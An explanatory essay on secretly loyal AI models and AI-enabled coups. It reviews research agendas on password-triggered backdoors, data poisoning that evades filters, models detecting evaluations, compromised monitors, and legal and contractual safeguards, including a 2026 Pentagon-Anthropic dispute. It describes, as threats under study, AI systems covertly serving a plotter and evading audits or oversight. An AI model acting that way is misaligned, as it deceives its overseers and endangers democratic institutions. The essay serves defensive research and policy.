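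One open problem is a loyalty that activates only when the model sees a secret password. Defenders who don't know the password could add several of their own, train the model to stop responding to them, and check whether the attacker's password has also stopped working. Success against a single attack is weak evidence that a defence works in general, since the defenders may have learned to beat only that attack. Davidson wants defences that also work against attacks the defenders have never seen.

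### Kwon and colleagues' research agenda

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) made the case to a wider audience at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They argue that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical solutions because they are designed to escape such oversight.

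*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty essentially as Forethought does, and excludes loyalties that arise by accident. It describes how xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions in July 2025. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, though it suggests how one might look from outside.

Kwon and colleagues distinguish secret loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. In the narrowest case, one password triggers one fixed action. In the broadest, the model looks for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation and uses its own judgement about how. Researchers have so far built only fairly narrow examples, and it is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad ones. They may therefore learn little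 from today's test models about the kind of loyalty that would be most useful in a coup.

Their agenda has five directions:

- build test models that cover both dimensions;
- measure how well existing defences work on them;
- find out which kinds of attack are practical;
- check whether an attacker could also compromise the AI systems that monitor other AI;
- learn to detect a loyalty in a finished model and remove it without knowing what triggers it.

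Their review of current defences explains these choices. Training data can look harmless and still pass on an unwanted trait. Models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. Interpretability research has a clear target, which is whether a model gives one person special weight in its decisions, but that may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the person. Monitoring a model in use can limit it to subtle, low-stakes actions, unless the attacker has also compromised the monitor, so they want governments to obtain testing tools independently of the systems being tested.

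A commenter on the summary objected that the research seemed "very dual use", meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. A co-author of the paper agreed, and suggested publishing studies of the test models without explaining how to make them. That seems sensible, although it makes the results harder for others to check. Davidson's programme is also dual use, because whenever the red team wins a round, it has produced an attack that beats the best available defence.

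### Banerjee and Aarne's wider programme

Banerjee and Aarne treat secret loyalties as one threat to AI integrity, a term close in meaning to Davidson's "system integrity". They recommend four kinds of defence. Infrastructure security is meant to prevent tampering, data auditing looks for poisoned material and records where data came from, and model auditing examines the trained system. AI control limits what a compromised model can do if the other three fail. They consider all four underdeveloped and want investment in all of them at once.

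They don't rely on data filters alone because, by an estimate in their report, even an extremely accurate filter can fail. In an experiment, a small, fixed amount of poisoned text was enough to create a simple hidden trigger, and they assume the same is true for a much larger model. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, but that would still be only about 0.0003% of the training data. The estimate may not apply to a broad loyalty, which is probably harder to create.

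They also doubt that auditors can find hidden behaviour just by questioning a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning small test models rarely revealed their secret loyalty, while inspecting the training data worked much better. This supports the data records in Plan A, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects the best-disguised poisoned data.

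Their four policy proposals are aimed at the US government. Intelligence agencies would test whether they can break into AI companies' systems, and private specialists would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security standards. A new centre would let companies and security agencies share information about attacks. Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, one each for detecting compromised models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI in use.

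These proposals address foreign espionage better than they address a coup. Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though they say executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls. But the lowest level of their proposed standards, which covers insiders, assumes attackers with up to $1 million and about ten experienced professionals. A chief executive who can direct the company's own AI workforce has far more than that. The exercises would also teach the government's own agencies how to get into every leading company's training systems, which is a serious drawback if the plotter might be a head of state.

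The three agendas differ mainly in emphasis. Davidson concentrates on contests between attackers and defenders, and divides the effort according to how secure companies are likely to be. Kwon and colleagues put more weight on building shared test models and measuring existing defences, which Davidson's contests would also need. Banerjee and Aarne give much more attention to ordinary security and to what government should do. The agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation, since Banerjee and Aarne thank Davidson for his feedback and base their proposed detection programme partly on his note. Davidson's approach has an advantage for coups in particular, because he asks what a defender needs when the attacker already has extensive access.

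### Whether a human attacker makes defence easier

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years. He argues that they are "strictly easier" to defend against than misaligned AI, but Davidson told Filan that a deliberate attacker makes the problem harder. The two claims are compatible because Davidson means that a hidden goal is harder to find when a person has helped the model conceal it, while Banerjee considers everything else a defender can do about that person. All five of Banerjee's reasons depend on there being a human attacker.

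Banerjee expects attackers to instruct a company's automated AI researchers to create secret loyalties, so defenders can monitor what people ask these systems to do. He thinks this will be much easier than monitoring the output of superhuman AI. However, he says senior executives can bypass monitoring, so logs of these requests would help only if those executives couldn't switch them off or edit them.

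A secret loyalty also has a particular beneficiary, so auditors can test for likely beneficiaries by name. Kwon and colleagues call this a "defensive foothold". Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority potential beneficiaries, mostly senior officials and company leaders, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if auditors include every technical insider with access to training. If an auditor tried each name in 100 situations, 25 names would take 2,500 tests and 2,000 names would take 200,000. Automated audits could probably manage either number. Choosing the situations is harder, because a narrow loyalty might stay inactive in all 100.

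If the defenders trace a loyalty to the person responsible, they can dismiss or prosecute that person and retrain the model with more confidence. Misalignment, by contrast, may return after retraining for the same reasons as before. Banerjee admits that this approach works less well against foreign intelligence services, which are hard to shut out completely. It would also work badly against a chief executive unless someone else had the power to remove them.

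Different companies' models are also unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check each other. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. Misalignment is more likely to affect every company at once if alignment is very hard. But cross-checking fails if one attacker gets into all the companies, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no other company's model can audit its models. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull that far ahead.

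His remaining reason is that defenders could reproduce an attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves. He calls this "a pretty weak claim", because such traces may not exist.

These arguments are most convincing for the case of an ordinary employee at one of several closely matched companies, and least convincing for the head of a company with a large lead, which is the kind of company coup that worries Davidson most. Banerjee wants to make an attack so difficult and risky that a rational person wouldn't try it, but he isn't confident that companies have the monitoring, logging and security this requires. He adds that deterrence requires a credible response as well as credible detection, so someone outside the plotter's control must be able to investigate and act on what the auditors find.

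## Research on laws, contracts and the distribution of power

Davidson also wants research on who controls advanced AI and what rules bind those people. Finding a secret loyalty in an AI system does little good unless someone has the authority to act on it, and looking for secret loyalties would not help if a president openly demanded obedient robots. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson listed some questions in this area that don't need a technical background.

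Some of Davidson's research questions ask how existing law governs automated military systems, who has legal authority over buying them, and who would by default have a say in their design and loyalties. These details matter most for an executive coup. If officials can use a technical specification to decide whose orders a robot obeys, Congress and the courts might not find out until the robots arrive.

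Davidson also asks which contract terms should bind governments and AI companies, and exactly which bodies should share access to the strongest capabilities. He says the 2025 report answers these questions only "on a very high level", so he wants people to draft contracts and design any national AI project in detail.

Drafting laws and contracts exposes disagreements that a general principle can hide. Nearly everyone accepts that military AI should follow the law, but a contract also has to settle whose interpretation of the law the system follows while a case is before the courts, who can inspect its logs, and what happens if the government wants a restriction removed. Forethought also argues for starting early, because dangerous capabilities could arrive quickly and a power-seeker can easily get rid of a clumsy rule that slows everyone down. It considers contracts especially promising because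 they are relatively easy to put in place and can let both sides veto dangerous uses. Laws are harder to pass than contracts are to sign, but they are also harder to undo.

### The main rules

Forethought proposes eight rules but stresses that it is unsure which would work best. Four of them would do the most to spread control over AI in government and the armed forces.

| Rule | How it would work | Route it blocks |
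|---|---|---|
| AI follows the law | Systems refuse illegal orders, including orders to join a coup | Most routes |
| No one person commands enough military AI for a coup | Orders pass through many officers, or need approval from several senior officials | A president or general using openly loyal machines |
| Military AI comes from several independent providers | Different AI developers' systems design and pilot the machines | One secret loyalty spreading through the armed forces |
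| Government AI serves no party | Systems do only their institution's official work, and several bodies oversee them | A gradual executive coup through surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution |

Requiring AI systems to obey the law would not stop them from helping with every step towards a coup, because some steps may be legal. An AI system doing engineering work, if trained to follow every lawful instruction, might agree to plant a secret loyalty in the next model. Forethought therefore wants a separate ban on AI systems helping to plant secret loyalties or get around a developer's security.

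There are two ways to divide military command. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general who wants a large force has to persuade many people. Or a large force could act together only if several people approve the order, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto the order. The first design preserves more of the protection that human soldiers provide now, since each officer can refuse.

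A requirement to buy weapons from several manufacturers also has to cover the AI used to design the weapons, because the rule fails if all the manufacturers use the same company's AI. The ban on partisan use is probably the hardest to enforce, because many of the tasks look legitimate on their own. For example, a request to investigate one opposition politician for tax fraud could be part of a campaign against all of them, but that is hard to detect from the request alone. Forethought proposes that reviewers look for patterns in the logs.

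Who should share access depends on the capability. Forethought would keep military research restricted but have several government bodies oversee it. It would give hacking capabilities first to people who protect critical systems, and AI research capabilities to a developer's employees and auditors. The public would usually have access to strategic advice capabilities. Where public access is too dangerous, a wide group that includes company boards, every political party and some foreign governments would get access on the same terms as the head of state.

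### Two companies' systems in one robot

In Davidson's example of companies checking each other, an OpenAI system controls a military robot and an Anthropic system can shut it down. If the OpenAI system secretly serves a plotter and tries to join a coup, the Anthropic system stops the robot. If only the Anthropic system is compromised, it can't order an attack.

Suppose two companies' AI systems each have a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. If the risks are independent, there is a 1% chance that both systems are compromised. But if half of each system's risk comes from a shared cause, such as one intelligence agency breaking into both companies, the chance is just over 5%. Much of the benefit of using two systems therefore depends on keeping the companies separate, and a third system with the same weakness would add little.

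A plotter could also exploit the power to shut robots down. A compromised Anthropic system could disable the army's robots while the plotter seized the capital with some other force, so the army would need a way to respond without them. The arrangement protects against secret loyalties, but it doesn't help if the government openly requires both companies to make their systems obey the president. The rules on command have to deal with that case.

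### Whether AI should always follow the law

Filan objected that a country can be too stable. The United States exists because part of the British state broke away illegally. AI that enforced the law without exception could prevent a justified secession, or keep an authoritarian state together permanently. The law is also often unclear. Filan said he was only 90% sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution provides for an army and a navy but not an air force.

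Davidson largely conceded the point. He had assumed that a sensible, nuanced version of today's law would leave people enough freedom to change it, but he now thought it might lock in too much. He imagined California declaring independence illegally but with the support of most of the country. An automated army would have to respond in some way, even if only by standing aside, and its designers would have determined that response in advance, perhaps without realising it.

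Davidson suggested that AI should predict how the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, judges who wanted to seize power could order the AI to help them. Filan thought good faith would be hard to define. Davidson replied that AI can work with fuzzy standards, much as people do.

Forethought considered other ways to handle unclear law. AI could try to infer what a rule's drafters intended, but that would give too much power to the drafters, who may have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. It could rely on its own reading, but then someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test systems on a huge number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on them.

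Having AI predict how good-faith judges would rule is a reasonable way to handle unclear law or a corrupt court. It doesn't answer Filan's point about secession, because an honest judge would presumably still rule that an illegal secession is illegal. Davidson also raised the possibility of AI that acts wisely in a crisis and weighs everyone's interests, but this would give the AI and its designers far more discretion. A more cautious option, which Forethought calls speculative, is to ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any uprising to human soldiers. The soldiers could still refuse orders, as they can now, and nobody would have to decide in advance which rebellions are justified. The country would have to keep enough human soldiers for their refusal to matter.

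### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may also be able to abolish the rules against it. Forethought accepts this but still expects safeguards to reduce the risk. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people will resist losing information or a share in decisions. A leader also has less excuse to abolish a safeguard with few drawbacks. Many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance, so denying them one may be enough. As long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support limits on everyone.

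The last argument gets weaker once it becomes clear who is ahead, because a president who already controls the best AI knows they would benefit from removing the limits. The point about opportunists seems stronger, but it applies best to people who have not yet formed a plan.

AI companies can easily change the safeguards they write. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, is close to what Forethought asked for. It lists a group of people, explicitly including Anthropic's own employees, using AI to seize power illegitimately among the worst possible outcomes. The California Law Review commentary *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* highlights a passage telling Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even at Anthropic's request. Anthropic compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire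 on peaceful protesters.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve changes to the constitution. He thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, which is fair given how difficult the questions it covers are. But Anthropic could require outside approval to weaken the ban on helping anyone seize power, and leave the rest easy to revise.

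OpenAI puts more weight on not imposing its own values. Its *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" that begin with human safety and human rights. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be ruling on morality very broadly. It also promises never to use hidden instructions to make products such as ChatGPT deliberately less objective, which would rule out the kind of change Davidson criticised Musk for. OpenAI's 2026 principles also oppose concentrating power in a few companies, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports.

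OpenAI's worry is relevant to coups because a company that decides which orders every AI system will refuse has a great deal of power itself. A narrow ban on illegitimate seizures of power mostly avoids this problem, since people who disagree about nearly everything else can support it. These documents show what the companies say they want, but not whether a model would refuse a skilled plotter who split the work into innocent-looking tasks.

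### Who controls Anthropic

Forethought recommends that AI companies have strong, independent boards so that no executive can change such rules alone. Anthropic's unusual arrangement for this, which it describes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is a body of five trustees whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in its success. In June 2026, Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* reported on a Harvard Law analysis warning that investors might be able to override the company's mission.

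The trust elects a majority of the board, so it could restrain the company's executives as well as its investors. Its value as a safeguard depends on who can change its powers and whether the trustees would use those powers against the executives. An investor veto would weaken the trust, but investors might resist an executive who tried to use the company's AI for personal power. None of this suggests that anyone at Anthropic plans to seize power.

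### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but its contract terms prohibited use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 the US government tried to remove those restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered that it be removed within 180 days.

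Courts have disagreed about whether Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was legal. He had used two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do business with it. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

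Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (20 November 2026), Morse expected the court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

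The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence so far on whether contract terms can restrain a government, although neither side was arguing about coups. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, while the Pentagon said it was worried about operations failing. Forethought was right that the government couldn't simply rewrite the terms, since Anthropic refused and they stayed in place. But even the August ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). One company's refusal protects little if a competitor will accept the government's terms, so the important rules need to apply to every supplier, probably by law.

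"Any lawful use" would also do little to prevent the executive coup Davidson describes. He isn't confident that current law forbids a robot army loyal to the president, and if it doesn't, a contract limited only by the law would allow one. The appeals court's concern is also a problem for his two-company robot, because that design depends on one supplier's AI being able to shut down another's. Generals are more likely to accept this design if the contract states exactly when a shutdown can happen and which officials can reverse it. Draft contracts could settle such details before the next dispute.

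### One national project or several

Merging the leading AI developers into one national project would avoid disputes between competing suppliers. Forethought accepts that it could also reduce racing, free up money for safety and make models harder to steal. But the government and army would then depend on a single supplier, so one secret loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they use. Outsiders might be unable to audit the project, as in the Prometheus story. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems.

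Davidson told Filan that a single project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the present situation, in which companies face few constraints and little stops a president from demanding AI without guardrails. He added that, with only a few companies, each might be in a weak position to refuse, a view the Pentagon dispute has since given some support. He thinks several regulated projects would be safer still, and that even two would provide much of the benefit because they could audit each other.

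Getting a government to adopt the good design would be difficult. Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any such project, several organisations to sell access to its systems, and no official to be able to decide too much alone. A government that merges its AI companies in a national emergency may be unwilling to accept these safeguards, and the president would help write the rules meant to limit presidential power. Preparing detailed plans in advance would make a good design more likely. It might also make centralisation look easier and safer than it is, so researchers should plan for the alternative of several regulated projects in at least as much detail.

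In 2026 the United States still had several private developers, but the executive branch gained more control over what they release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes a de facto licensing system. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

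The legal basis is doubtful. Just Security's analysis of the order concludes that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without authority from an existing or new law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export rules fit the Anthropic case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal arbitrary and says it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company had motivated it.

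Early government access can make a company coup harder, because officials may notice dangerous capabilities that a developer has kept to itself. But it can make an executive coup easier if only the president's own officials have that access and they can also hold back a release from everyone else. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner's list of unknowns includes which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments. Forethought wants such information shared with members of Congress from every major party and with independent auditors, even when secrecy is necessary. With the framework, they could check who can use the models before release and for what purpose.
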